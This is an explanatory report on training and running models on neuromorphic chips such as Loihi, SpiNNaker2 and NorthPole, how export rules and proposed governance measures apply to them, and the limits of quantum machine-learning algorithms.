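Renner and colleagues ran the whole of backpropagation on Loihi without using a conventional computer. They believe they were the first to do so with the exact algorithm and a spiking network. This is awkward on Loihi because errors have to travel backwards through the network, but the chip's connections carry spikes in only one direction. Errors can also be negative, which spikes cannot be, and each connection has access only to information from the neurons at its two ends.

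The solution is a ring of 12 neurons that passes a single spike around repeatedly. At each step, the spike brings one part of the network close to its threshold, so that only this part can respond. In steps 1 to 3, the image passes through the three layers. In step 4, the chip compares the output with the correct answer. During the remaining steps, it sends the error back through separate copies of the weights, once for connections that should grow stronger and once for those that should grow weaker. A weight changes when the neurons at both ends fire in the same step.

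After 60 passes through the training images, the network recognised 95.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, a larger version reached 79%, while a conventional network of the same size reached 84.4%. The larger version has 784 inputs, 400 middle neurons and 10 outputs, giving it about 318,000 weights.

Learning used most of the energy. Each training image took 1.5 milliseconds and about 0.59 millijoules. Once the network had finished learning, a stripped-down version could classify an image with 0.0025 millijoules, around 240 times less. On a conventional chip, a training step takes only about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. (The figure of 0.0025 millijoules matches the one that Kashif and colleagues give for Loihi 2. Renner and colleagues measured it on the first Loihi, and it leaves out the power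 that the chip draws when idle.)

Béna and colleagues used EventProp to train a much smaller network, with 5 inputs, 120 middle neurons and 3 outputs, on a SpiNNaker2 chip. The network learned to tell which part of a yin-yang symbol a point belongs to, and the results closely matched a simulation on conventional hardware. The error messages are signed floating-point numbers instead of spikes, so training on a neuromorphic chip can involve the kind of arithmetic counted under existing AI rules.

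The team also compared the chip with a consumer GPU, NVIDIA's RTX 4070. SpiNNaker2 drew 0.45 watts and the GPU drew 13.5, 30 times as much. But SpiNNaker2 took 61 milliseconds for a step that the GPU finished in 6.6. Multiplying power by time gives about 27 millijoules for SpiNNaker2 and 89 for the GPU, so SpiNNaker2 used roughly a third of the energy. The GPU figure leaves out the rest of the computer, and including it would widen the gap. But the network had only 960 weights, which left almost all of the GPU idle.

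*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* reports newer results for a different kind of learning. The chip learns new categories while in use by storing up to 300 prototypes of 1,280 numbers each. These 384,000 values outnumber the weights in Renner and colleagues' network and take up only 41 of the chip's 128 cores. The chip writes each prototype once and never adjusts it. If it misclassifies an example, it adds another prototype. This could be very useful for a robot or sensor that encounters unfamiliar objects, but it is closer to remembering examples than to training a deep network.

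### What the efficiency figures measure

Neuromorphic chips are much better at running trained models than at training them, although the reported gains depend heavily on what researchers include in the measurement. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that SpiNNaker2 had clear advantages in time and energy during computation. But moving data on and off the chip took 10 to 100 times more energy than it did on the ordinary processor and GPU used for comparison. For a short task, that overhead could cancel the saving.

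Kashif and colleagues also write that each research group used to choose its own tasks and units, such as synaptic operations per second or joules per inference, so nobody could compare the chips properly. NeuroBench, a shared set of tests that universities and companies proposed in 2023, is meant to fix this by measuring accuracy, delay and energy the same way on every platform.

The best-known efficiency figure, NorthPole's 73-fold advantage over an H100, comes from *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, in which Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) put each of the 14 layers of a 3-billion-parameter model on its own card and split the output layer across two more. The 16 cards produced 28,356 tokens a second and drew 672 watts.

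For comparison, the team ran the same model on several NVIDIA GPUs. The result depends on how many requests the GPU handles at once:

| Hardware | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 | 42.2 | – |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 times |
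| L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 46 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

The H100 is inefficient with a single request because it has to fetch every weight from separate memory chips for each token, leaving its arithmetic circuits idle most of the time. With 16 requests, it fetches each weight once for all of them, and its efficiency rises eightfold. NorthPole is still ahead in every comparison in the table, even though it is made with an older manufacturing process. The L4 comes closest to it in efficiency but takes 46 times as long to deliver each token to a user.

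The comparison favoured NorthPole in two ways. NorthPole used 4-bit numbers for both the weights and the values passing between layers, whereas the GPUs used 16-bit numbers for those values because the team knew of no suitable 4-bit software for GPUs. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute most of NorthPole's advantage to its on-chip memory and a smaller part to precision. They also assumed that an H100 always draws its rated maximum of 700 watts. If it drew half that while serving a single user, the advantage would shrink from a factor of 73 to about 36.

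All of these figures cover only the cards. DeBole and colleagues later built a full rack of 288 cards, which draws 30 kilowatts with its servers and can run 18 copies of the 3-billion-parameter model. At the speed measured in the earlier test, the rack would generate about 510,000 tokens a second, or 17 tokens a second per watt, compared with 42 for the cards alone. GPUs need servers too, so this does not eliminate NorthPole's lead, but the rack figure is a better guide to electricity costs.

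Larger models need many more cards, because everything has to fit into on-chip memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 84 cards, and the rack can run three copies. The team calculates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion parameters, would need 440 cards in two racks. The 4-bit weights of a model with a trillion parameters would fill the on-chip memory of about 2,600 cards, and the text it was working on would need more.

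Appuswamy and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on other hardware before running it on NorthPole. They first trained it on a trillion tokens of computer code using 16-bit numbers, then on another 8.5 billion tokens so that it would work with 4-bit numbers. On a programming test, it scored 0.292 on NorthPole, compared with 0.300 for the original on a GPU.

### Language models on Loihi 2

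Language models are harder to run on Loihi 2, because it stores only 8-bit weights and works best when many values are zero. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model designed to avoid matrix multiplication. Apart from a common scale factor, every large table of weights contains only −1, 0 and +1, so multiplying by a weight becomes adding, subtracting or skipping. The model keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. It has 370 million parameters in 24 blocks, and each block fits on one chip.

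The team estimated its speed and energy use from a preliminary version on Loihi 2 hardware, and ran the same model on an H100. Both chips handled a single request:

| Task | Loihi 2, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | Loihi 2, millijoules per token | H100, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new text | 41.5 | about 13 | 405 | about 10,000 |
| Reading a 500-token prompt | 6,632 | 11,400 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
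| Reading a 16,000-token prompt | 6,632 | 84,600 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 is three times as fast as the H100 when the model generates text, and it uses about a twenty-fifth of the energy. The model must finish each token before starting the next, so the H100 can do little work in parallel. When the model processes a long prompt, all the tokens are available from the start and the H100 can process them together. It is then 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and uses a quarter of the energy per token.

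Training is much more like reading than writing, because the whole text is known in advance and developers process many long passages at once. If the pattern in the table holds for larger models, Loihi 2 loses its advantage under the conditions of a training run.

The model is weak. It averaged 39.6% on six standard language tests, compared with 41.1% for a conventional model of the same size and 51.1% for a Qwen model with 500 million parameters. Abreu and colleagues think better training would close much of the gap to Qwen. Converting the model to Loihi's number formats did not reduce its accuracy.

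Later claims are larger but rest on less direct evidence. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites work in which systems with several Loihi 2 chips used up to ten times less energy than small GPUs and ran up to four times as fast. Richter and colleagues expect their version with extra zeros to run up to 37 times as fast as a standard model on a small GPU and use a sixteenth of the energy per token. This projection combines the original model's measured speed on Loihi 2 with a calculation of how much the zeros should help.

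Richter and colleagues also write that the multiplication-free design is the only billion-parameter language model deployed on neuromorphic hardware. This makes sense only if NorthPole does not count as neuromorphic, since IBM had already run an 8-billion-parameter model on it. The definition of "neuromorphic" will matter to anyone who writes a rule for such chips.

### Spiking models trained on GPUs

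The SpikingBrain models, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, use spiking ideas but were trained without spiking hardware. Pan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. They changed its structure and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese firm MetaX. This produced one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for each token.

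The neurons in these models are simpler than the leaky one described above. Pan and colleagues found that the leak makes large models unstable and harder to train, and that a fixed threshold leaves many neurons silent or overactive, so they removed the leak and let the threshold adapt to the voltage. During training, each neuron produces a whole number in a single step, and a GPU can multiply that number in the usual way. The number would become a series of spikes only when the model runs on event-driven hardware.

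In that form, about 69% of the possible spikes would be absent, which could save considerable energy on a suitable chip. The model's most striking result is its speed on long prompts. Given a prompt of 4 million tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version produces its first token more than 100 times as fast as a standard model. This speedup comes from a form of attention that needs less computation. It has little to do with spikes and appears on ordinary GPUs.

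In April 2026, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) described a successor in *SpikingBrain2.0*. They converted Qwen3-4B into a model with 5 billion parameters in less than 7,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, or about nine days on 32 of them. The new model kept more than 95% of the original's performance on a broad set of tests. Users can run it with spikes on neuromorphic chips or with 8-bit floating-point numbers on recent NVIDIA GPUs. In simulation, the neuromorphic circuit was 70.6% smaller and used 46.5% less power than an 8-bit design.

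These projects suggest that the training problem matters less for inference than for the rest of AI development. A developer can convert an existing language model into a spiking one with little compute, but the original must first be trained, and so far that has been done on GPUs or similar chips. The SpikingBrain2.0 paper states that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training.

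### How far on-chip training is from the frontier

The rule of six operations per weight for each training example allows a rough comparison of these experiments. By this rule, training Renner and colleagues' clothing network with conventional arithmetic would take 6 × 318,000 weights × 60,000 images × 40 passes, or about 5 × 10^12 operations. The spiking chip performs fewer because it skips silent neurons.

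| Model | Where the training took place | Weights used per example or token | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing recognition, Renner and colleagues | Loihi | 318,000 | 5 × 10^12 |
| SpikingBrain-7B, further training only | MetaX GPUs | 7 billion | 6 × 10^21 |
| Model for the NorthPole test | Off the chip | 3 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Example of a frontier model | GPUs | 1 trillion | 10^26 |

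The frontier run used about 10^26 operations, roughly 20 trillion times as many as the 5 × 10^12 used for the training on Loihi. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 5 × 10^12 operations in about a hundredth of a second, although a network this small could never bring it to that utilisation. Someone may well have trained a larger network on a neuromorphic chip by late 2026, but even a run a million times as large as the one on Loihi would have to be another 20 million times larger to reach 10^26 operations.

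Energy efficiency does not close the gap either. Renner and colleagues found that Loihi used about a hundredth of the power of a GPU when both learned from a few images at a time, but frontier developers keep their GPUs much busier. On the digit network, Loihi used 0.59 millijoules per training image, or about 600 trillionths of a joule for each conventional operation it replaced. An H100 that draws 700 watts at 40% utilisation uses about 1.75 trillionths of a joule per operation. By this estimate, Loihi would use more than 300 times as much energy for the same amount of training. Loihi is an older research chip that Intel did not design for this task, so a purpose-built successor should do far better, but it would have to make up that 300-fold difference before it saved any energy.

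The comparison assumes that a neuromorphic system would need as much training arithmetic as a conventional one. Supporters of brain-inspired computing can reasonably object that a different way of learning might need much less, as the human brain seems to. If someone showed this with a capable model, the number of operations would be a poor measure of what the machine could do. The local learning rules that might make this reduction possible have worked on spoken commands and small images, but nobody has yet used them to train a competitive language model.

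## Which rules reach neuromorphic chips, and what has been proposed

Nobody is close to training a frontier model on a neuromorphic chip, but export rules already cover some of these chips. The US control list has an old entry for "neural computers" that covers machines based on how they work, with no minimum speed. The newer entry for AI chips, 3A090, covers chips based on how fast they do arithmetic. Intel's Loihi 2 probably falls under the old entry, and IBM's NorthPole probably falls under neither.

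### "Neural computers"

The old entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agree on changes to a shared list by consensus at an annual meeting, then write them into national law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) explains that the United States has committed to controlling every item on that list. Neural computers are item 4.A.4 on the shared list and ECCN 4A004 on the American one. British law has the same entry, also numbered 4A004.

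The entry was still in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, in August 2026. It defines a neural computer as a device "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or of several neurons. The hardware itself must also be able to learn, which the entry describes as a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between the device's components "based on previous data".

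Loihi 2 fits this definition well. Its circuits calculate the voltages of artificial neurons, and the chip can apply learning rules that change connection weights while it runs. Even if a strict reading also requires the chip to change the number of connections, Loihi 2 would probably still qualify, because a weight that falls to zero in effect removes a connection. SpiNNaker2 is a harder case because its processors are general-purpose, and software supplies both the neurons and the learning. An exporter could argue that nothing in its hardware is specially able to change connections.

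NorthPole lacks the required capability because it only runs models that IBM trained on other machines. NorthPole resembles the brain mainly in where it keeps its memory, which is not part of the definition.

A GPU changes weights on the basis of previous data when it trains a network, but the weights are numbers in its memory, and the training software determines how they change, as it could on any processor. US officials evidently don't think the entry covers GPUs, since they wrote a separate one for AI chips in 2022.

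4A004 has no performance cut-off, so it covers a single small learning chip as well as a machine with a thousand of them. The control is fairly light, however. Exporters need a licence to send a neural computer to China, but not to close allies such as Germany or Japan, and an exception allows unlicensed shipments worth up to $5,000 to some destinations. If the machine also contains chips fast enough for 3A090, the stricter AI-chip controls apply too. Those controls expressly include analogue computers, so calculating with voltages would not exempt a mixed-signal machine.

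The US list also used to name "neural network integrated circuits", in paragraph 3A001.a.9. Officials have since deleted that item, and the paragraph is now marked "Reserved". In its 2018 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped a control on robots with three-dimensional vision because of "insufficient connection to military capabilities", and several other controls because technology had moved on. Either reason could apply to neural network circuits, which phone makers now build into ordinary handsets. The deletion may matter little for learning chips, because 4A004 also covers components specially designed for neural computers.

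### The 2018 search for emerging technologies

In November 2018 the US Commerce Department asked the public which "emerging technologies" might need export controls. Its list of candidates included neural networks and AI chips, which made a broad control on AI research seem possible, but the rules that followed were much narrower.

Some of these controls came in May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) adopted items that the Wassenaar members had agreed on the previous December. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2018) lists that year's additions, including certain microwave transistors, platforms for launching rockets from aircraft, and encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The members did not change the category for computers, so the definition of a neural computer stayed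 the same.

In January 2020 the United States added a control on software for training neural networks. According to Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software*, it covers only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, to analyse geospatial imagery automatically. In August 2022 the Bureau added controls on two semiconductor materials and on software for designing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, the newest kind, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*. The control on AI chips followed that October.

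None of these measures singles out neuromorphic hardware. Officials started with whole fields of research and ended up controlling particular tools, one application and chips above a certain speed. A control on "neural networks" in general would have covered software that millions of people already had.

### Scoring NorthPole

NorthPole is a good test of 3A090 because it is one of the fastest chips described as neuromorphic, and its operations are easy to count. IBM says it performs about 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 1,600 (200 × 8), and its performance density is about 2 (1,600 divided by its die area of 800 square millimeters).

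IBM's figures for a whole rack give almost the same score. The rack's 288 cards together perform 115,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or about 399.3 trillion each, and multiplying that by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 1,597. Calculating from the chip's design gives a slightly higher score. Each of its 256 cores can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle, so at 400 million cycles a second the chip can perform about 210 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of about 1,680.

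These estimates fall on both sides of 1,600, one of the cut-offs in 3A090, but NorthPole meets none of that entry's tests. A chip that scores between 1,600 and 2,400 is covered only if its density is at least 3.2, and NorthPole's is about 2. Above 2,400, a density of 1.6 would be enough, but NorthPole would have to be about 50% faster to reach 2,400.

The result depends on how IBM counts operations. The calculation above assumes that IBM counts a multiply-accumulate step as two, as chip makers normally do. If IBM counts it as one, the TPP doubles to about 3,200 and the density to 4, and paragraph 3A090.b.1 covers the chip. An exporter would have to confirm the counting method with IBM's engineers before shipping the chip.

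A newer version could also fall under the control without being any faster. If a finer manufacturing process shrank the same design below 500 square millimetres, its density would reach 3.2 and paragraph b.2 would cover it, provided its TPP was at least 1,600.

NorthPole's 12-nanometre process is fine enough to trigger the presumption that applies to foundries, but the foundry could easily overcome it by attesting that the chip has 22 billion transistors, which is below the limit of 30 billion.

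NorthPole's TPP understates how well it runs language models. Sixteen cards have a combined TPP of about 25,600, or 1.6 times an H100's, yet in IBM's test they produced about eight times as many tokens a second as one H100 serving 16 users. Much of that advantage comes from fast memory on the chip, which TPP doesn't measure.

The January 2026 licensing policy for China includes a memory speed limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second, but only DRAM, the type GPUs use for their main memory, counts towards it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). NorthPole's on-chip memory delivers 13,000 gigabytes a second, twice the limit, but none of this counts because the memory is SRAM. This exclusion makes no difference to NorthPole today, because its TPP is too low for the control to apply, but it would matter for a faster chip with the same design.

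Loihi 2 would score far below NorthPole under any plausible way of counting spikes. To reach a TPP of 1,600 with 8-bit weights, it would have to use each of its 120 million connections more than 800,000 times a second. In the language-model test described earlier, it processed 6,632 tokens a second.

| Chip | "Neural computer" (4A004) | Advanced AI chip (3A090) |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Probably yes | No |
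| NorthPole | Probably no | No, if IBM counts operations in the usual way |
| H100 | No | Yes |

Among neuromorphic chips, the export list most strictly controls those that can learn on the chip, whatever their speed. The most complete proposal for new rules also focuses on this ability.

### A proposal for chips that keep learning

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif and colleagues argue that current AI rules assume a developer finishes training a model before documenting and selling it. They focus on the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and find that both rely on methods that fail for chips that learn while in use.

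Besides objecting to compute thresholds, they argue that inspecting a model's weights no longer works, because the weights may have changed a day after an auditor examines them. Kashif and colleagues extend this point to every common form of audit, whether auditors only feed a system inputs and study the outputs, examine its weights and internal signals, or check the records of how developers built it. All of these audits need the system to stay the same long enough for their findings to remain true.

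Rules on training data have a similar problem. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their datasets and check that the data is representative, but a chip that learns from its surroundings has no finished dataset. It may learn from people who never agreed to provide data and pick up a bias that even its developer cannot see. Kashif and colleagues worry most about medical devices and self-driving vehicles, where the behaviour that led to an accident might be impossible to reproduce or explain.

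They propose two new measurements. The makers of chips for small devices would have to publish the energy per inference, in joules, that a chip needs to produce one output on a standard test. Chips that can learn would also report a weight-change ratio:

WTR = ΔW_flags ÷ W_total

ΔW_flags is the number of weights that changed during a set period, and W_total is the total number of connections. Kashif and colleagues say that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection, so such a chip would only need to count the flags.

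Suppose a heart monitor has a million connections and reports the ratio of changed weights to total weights after every 1,000 heartbeats. If 2,000 weights changed, the ratio is 0.002 and the device is almost stable. If 150,000 change in the next period, the ratio rises to 0.15, perhaps because the wearer started a new medicine, a sensor slipped, or someone tampered with the device. With a limit of 0.05, the monitor could switch to a restricted mode until somebody checked it. The manufacturer would not have to disclose the weights themselves.

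Kashif and colleagues also want regulators to classify systems by architecture, according to whether their weights stay fixed, keep changing or exist as analogue states. They want future chips to have audit functions built into the hardware, such as a protected area for logs or a fixed limit on energy use. They recommend that countries coordinate through bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, because national rules might otherwise be incompatible.

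### Problems with the evidence and the measurements

Kashif and colleagues use NorthPole as their main example, but it lacks the properties that concern them. They group it with event-driven chips and suggest that it needs roughly a hundredth of the H100's operations for similar accuracy. But NorthPole ran an ordinary language model with three billion parameters, which needs about six billion operations per token on either chip. A literal count of floating-point operations would miss NorthPole's 4-bit integer arithmetic, but Hooker found the same loophole for quantised models on any chip.

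They also cite the NorthPole test to support the claim that neuromorphic systems update themselves continuously as new data arrives. But NorthPole does not learn, so an auditor can inspect its weights as easily as those of any other model.

Neuromorphic chips that can learn can often run with learning switched off. After Renner and colleagues trained their digit network on Loihi, they ran a stripped-down version that only classified images. A regulator could require products to have learning switched off too. A spiking chip in that state raises no special problem for audits, but a phone or car that keeps retraining its model on a GPU does. If the concern is learning after sale, a rule based on architecture would therefore cover some devices that don't learn and miss others that do.

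Energy per inference is useful to buyers, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do. Kashif and colleagues cite a comparison in which a GPU uses at least 4,000 times as much energy as a Loihi chip, although both systems only read digits. A fixed limit on energy would also restrict efficient chips the least. One joule is enough to read 400,000 digits at Loihi's rate, but at most 100 on the GPU.

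In IBM's test, NorthPole's 16 cards used about 24 millijoules per token. Inspectors could also use this figure, together with a site's electricity use, to estimate the maximum number of tokens the site could produce. That would be evidence of how heavily somebody used a model, but not of how dangerous the model was.

The weight-change ratio has a different weakness, because it counts changes regardless of their size or effect. In the continual-learning experiment on Loihi 2, adding one prototype changes at most 1,280 of 384,000 stored values, a ratio of about 0.003, but it can teach the chip to recognise a new kind of object. A harmless recalibration might shift every weight slightly and produce a ratio of 1. Any fixed limit would need testing on the particular device, and a manufacturer would still have to check what a flagged device had learned.

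Whoever controls the device may also control the log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines a related idea, meters inside AI chips that count the chips' operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. The survey rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to deploy them widely.

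Adding the circuits would be easier than stopping a determined owner from altering the count. One design in the survey uses up to 10,000 security blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each, for a maximum of 400 million transistors. That is 0.5% of the transistors in an H100 and would be 1.8% of those in a NorthPole. A small chip could use fewer blocks.

The choice of devices also weakens the argument about compute thresholds. A heart monitor will never come near the AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models, whatever chip it uses. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are the ones that matter for medical devices, depend on a system's purpose and have no compute threshold. The Act also allows for systems that keep learning after sale. Under Article 43, a manufacturer can describe the expected changes in advance, and the device needs no new assessment as long as it stays within them.

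### Devices that learn in the field

Even so, Kashif and colleagues can reasonably reply that a manufacturer can only describe changes it expects, while learning chips are often put in devices to handle situations that nobody foresaw. This argument does not depend on NorthPole or on operation counts. Suppose a company sells 10,000 heart monitors that adapt to their wearers. After six months there are 10,000 different networks, and the certificate describes none of them exactly. If one monitor misses a heart attack, its weights may have changed again before an investigator can examine it.

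Ordinary AI products rarely have this problem on the same scale, because a company usually trains one model and sends every customer the same copy. Low-power chips make it practical for each device to learn separately, often with a poor network connection and no one monitoring it. Engineers are already exploring neuromorphic sensors for wearable and implanted health monitors, so the problem could arise long before anyone trains a large model on neuromorphic hardware.

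Saving copies of the weights would solve part of the problem. At one byte each, the 384,000 values in the Loihi 2 experiment would take up less than half a megabyte, and all 120 million connections on the chip would take up 120 megabytes. A car could easily store a copy every day. Copies are less useful for mixed-signal chips, because the same weights behave slightly differently on each chip, so an investigator would also need the original device.

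The weight-change ratio makes more sense for an implant, which has less power and storage to spare and whose weights might reveal private information about the wearer. The ratio would take only a few bytes to record, and whenever it passed an agreed limit, the implant could run a short set of stored test signals. If the answers had become worse, the implant could go back to the last version that passed.

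## How quantum algorithms could speed up machine learning, and what limits them

A neuromorphic chip does much the same work as a GPU but skips operations that don't affect the result. A quantum computer, by contrast, is far slower at each step than an ordinary chip, so it is useful only if an algorithm can reach the answer in far fewer steps. Researchers have found several such algorithms for machine learning, but nobody has used any of them to train a competitive language model.

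### Where the speed-up comes from

If a quantum computer tried every answer at once, as popular accounts often say, measuring it would return just one of them at random, which is no better than guessing.

The gain comes from interference. Each possible measurement result has an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative and whose square is the result's probability. If a calculation can reach the same result in several ways, the amplitudes of those ways add up, and a positive one can cancel a negative one.

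Suppose a computer must check whether two hidden bits are equal. An ordinary computer has to read both. A quantum computer puts a qubit into an equal superposition of "first position" and "second position" and reads the data once, which flips the sign of the amplitude for any position that holds a 1. A final gate then combines the two amplitudes. Their sum determines the amplitude of the result "equal", and their difference determines the amplitude of "different".

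| Hidden bits | Signs after one reading | Amplitude of "equal" | Amplitude of "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | + and + | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | − and − | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | + and − | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | − and + | 0 | −1 |

One reading answers the question with certainty, without revealing either bit. Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm saves much more computation in a similar way. The problem contains a hidden repeating pattern, and the amplitudes cancel for nearly every result that does not fit the pattern's length.

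### Searching

Grover's 1996 search algorithm works on almost any problem, but its speedup is smaller. It starts with N candidates and a test that identifies the right one. All candidates start with the same amplitude, 1/√N. Each round flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which at first raises the right one by about 2/√N. After about 0.79 × √N rounds, a measurement almost certainly returns the right answer. For a million candidates, that takes about 785 rounds, whereas an ordinary computer needs 500,000 tests on average.

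Grover's algorithm does little for training. A toy network with 100 one-bit weights has 2^100 possible settings, so the algorithm would need about 9 × 10^14 rounds, and each round would have to run the network on the training data. Ordinary training doesn't need this blind search because the backward pass computes which way to move every weight.

Grover's algorithm could still help with smaller searches, but its quadratic speed-up may not outweigh the overhead of error correction. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, cite an estimate that quadratic speed-ups will not give a practical advantage on early error-corrected machines unless that overhead becomes much smaller. A separate comparison of projected hardware reached a similar conclusion.

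### Solving linear equations

In 2009, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published the algorithm behind most hopes for an exponential speed-up. Their algorithm, HHL, solves systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers, b is a known list and x is the list to find. Regression and several simple classifiers can be written as such systems.

An ordinary computer must store all N numbers in x. HHL stores them as the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so 30 qubits are enough for a billion unknowns. It prepares b as a quantum state, splits it into the directions that A only stretches, works out the stretch factor for each, and divides by it. Suppose A doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged, and b has a component of 1 along each. The solution has components 0.5 and 1, so the final amplitudes are in the ratio 1 to 2, and a measurement returns the first direction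 20% of the time and the second 80%.

The number of steps grows with a power of log N rather than with N. For this to work, A must be sparse, with few non-zero entries in each row, and its largest stretch factor must not be too many times its smallest. Most of the difficulty comes from two further assumptions, that the data is already available in superposition and that the user can accept a quantum state as the answer.

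Data starts out in ordinary memory and has to be loaded into the quantum computer. One gate can take in only a few numbers, so loading a billion arbitrary numbers takes around a billion gates, which eliminates the exponential speedup before the algorithm starts. According to Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, many analyses assume that the interface for loading data already exists and don't count the resources it needs.

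Engineers have proposed quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer read many addresses in superposition. But Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that a QRAM needs so much error correction and control that the ordinary processors keeping it running could often solve the problem themselves.

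Reading out the result is just as hard. If x held the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, 40 qubits could store it, but measuring them yields only 40 bits and destroys the state. At 8 bits per weight, the weights total 8 trillion bits, so recovering them would take at least 200 billion runs of the whole algorithm. A simple measurement also loses the sign of each number, because the probability of each outcome depends on the number's square. HHL therefore suits questions with a short answer, such as an average or the label for a single case.

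### Tang's classical algorithm

In 2017 Kerenidis and Prakash avoided the readout problem by choosing a task with a short answer, recommending a product to a customer. They assumed that a QRAM held the table of customers' preferences, and their algorithm appeared to be exponentially faster than any classical one.

In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that most of this advantage came from the assumption about the data. Measuring a quantum state that encodes a list of numbers returns a position in the list, with a probability proportional to the square of the number there. For the list (3, 4), the probabilities are 36% for the first position and 64% for the second. An ordinary computer can draw the same samples if the data is stored in a suitable structure in ordinary memory. Because large entries come up most often, a modest number of sampled rows and columns can approximate the whole table. Tang's algorithm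 makes recommendations this way, and the amount of computation it needs does not depend directly on the size of the table.

Tang and other researchers soon extended the method, called "dequantization", to more quantum learning algorithms, including one for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data varies.

Tang's method works best when a few patterns explain most of the data. Chakrabarti and colleagues measure this with ρ, which they calculate by taking the square root of the sum of all squared entries, then dividing it by the largest stretch factor. When one pattern dominates, ρ is close to 1. For a large sparse table whose stretch factors are all similar, ρ is close to √N, so the classical running time does depend on N. Tang's method does not remove HHL's advantage in such cases, although the loading problem remains.

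Chakrabarti and colleagues also settled how much of an advantage remains after dequantization. Given the same kind of access to the data, the quantum algorithms need about ρ readings, while the best classical algorithms need about ρ^4. If ρ is 10, that is roughly 10 readings compared with 10,000. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found a proof that no classical algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. This fourth-power gap is much more promising than the quadratic gap from Grover's algorithm.

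However, the comparison leaves out the time needed to load the data. In the tables used for the proof, the classical algorithm needs about ρ^4 readings because it can do little better than read every entry, and writing those entries into a QRAM would also take about ρ^4 steps. The quantum computer is faster overall only if the table is already loaded or if users ask many questions about it.

### Trainable circuits and barren plateaus

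Trainable quantum circuits are more like neural networks. The user encodes an input, such as a small image, in the starting state of the qubits. The circuit applies gates with adjustable angles that act as weights. An ordinary computer averages many measurements to get a prediction, compares it with the correct answer, and adjusts the angles. These circuits can be short enough to run on today's machines, and they don't need QRAM if the inputs are small.

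As the circuits grow, though, they usually become impossible to train. With many qubits and general-purpose gates, nearly every setting of the angles gives almost the same error, so there is no visible slope to follow. Researchers call this a barren plateau. If the variance of the error across settings halves with every added qubit, the errors of two settings typically differ by about 3 × 10^-8 at 50 qubits. Detecting that difference takes about 10^15 measurements, because the random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. Each further qubit doubles the number needed.

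Researchers have designed many circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus, which appear because the calculation spreads over an exponentially large space. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) examined the common designs and found that each avoids plateaus by keeping the calculation in a small part of that space. This is a weakness because a classical computer can keep track of that small part too.

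For example, suppose a circuit has 100 qubits in a row and five layers of gates, each gate joining two neighbours, and only one qubit is measured at the end. Only gates whose effects can reach that qubit influence the result, and they touch at most ten qubits. A classical computer can ignore the other gates and simulate those ten qubits using 1,024 numbers. If a complicated quantum process produced the starting state, measuring that state beforehand may require a quantum computer, but training can then run on a classical one.

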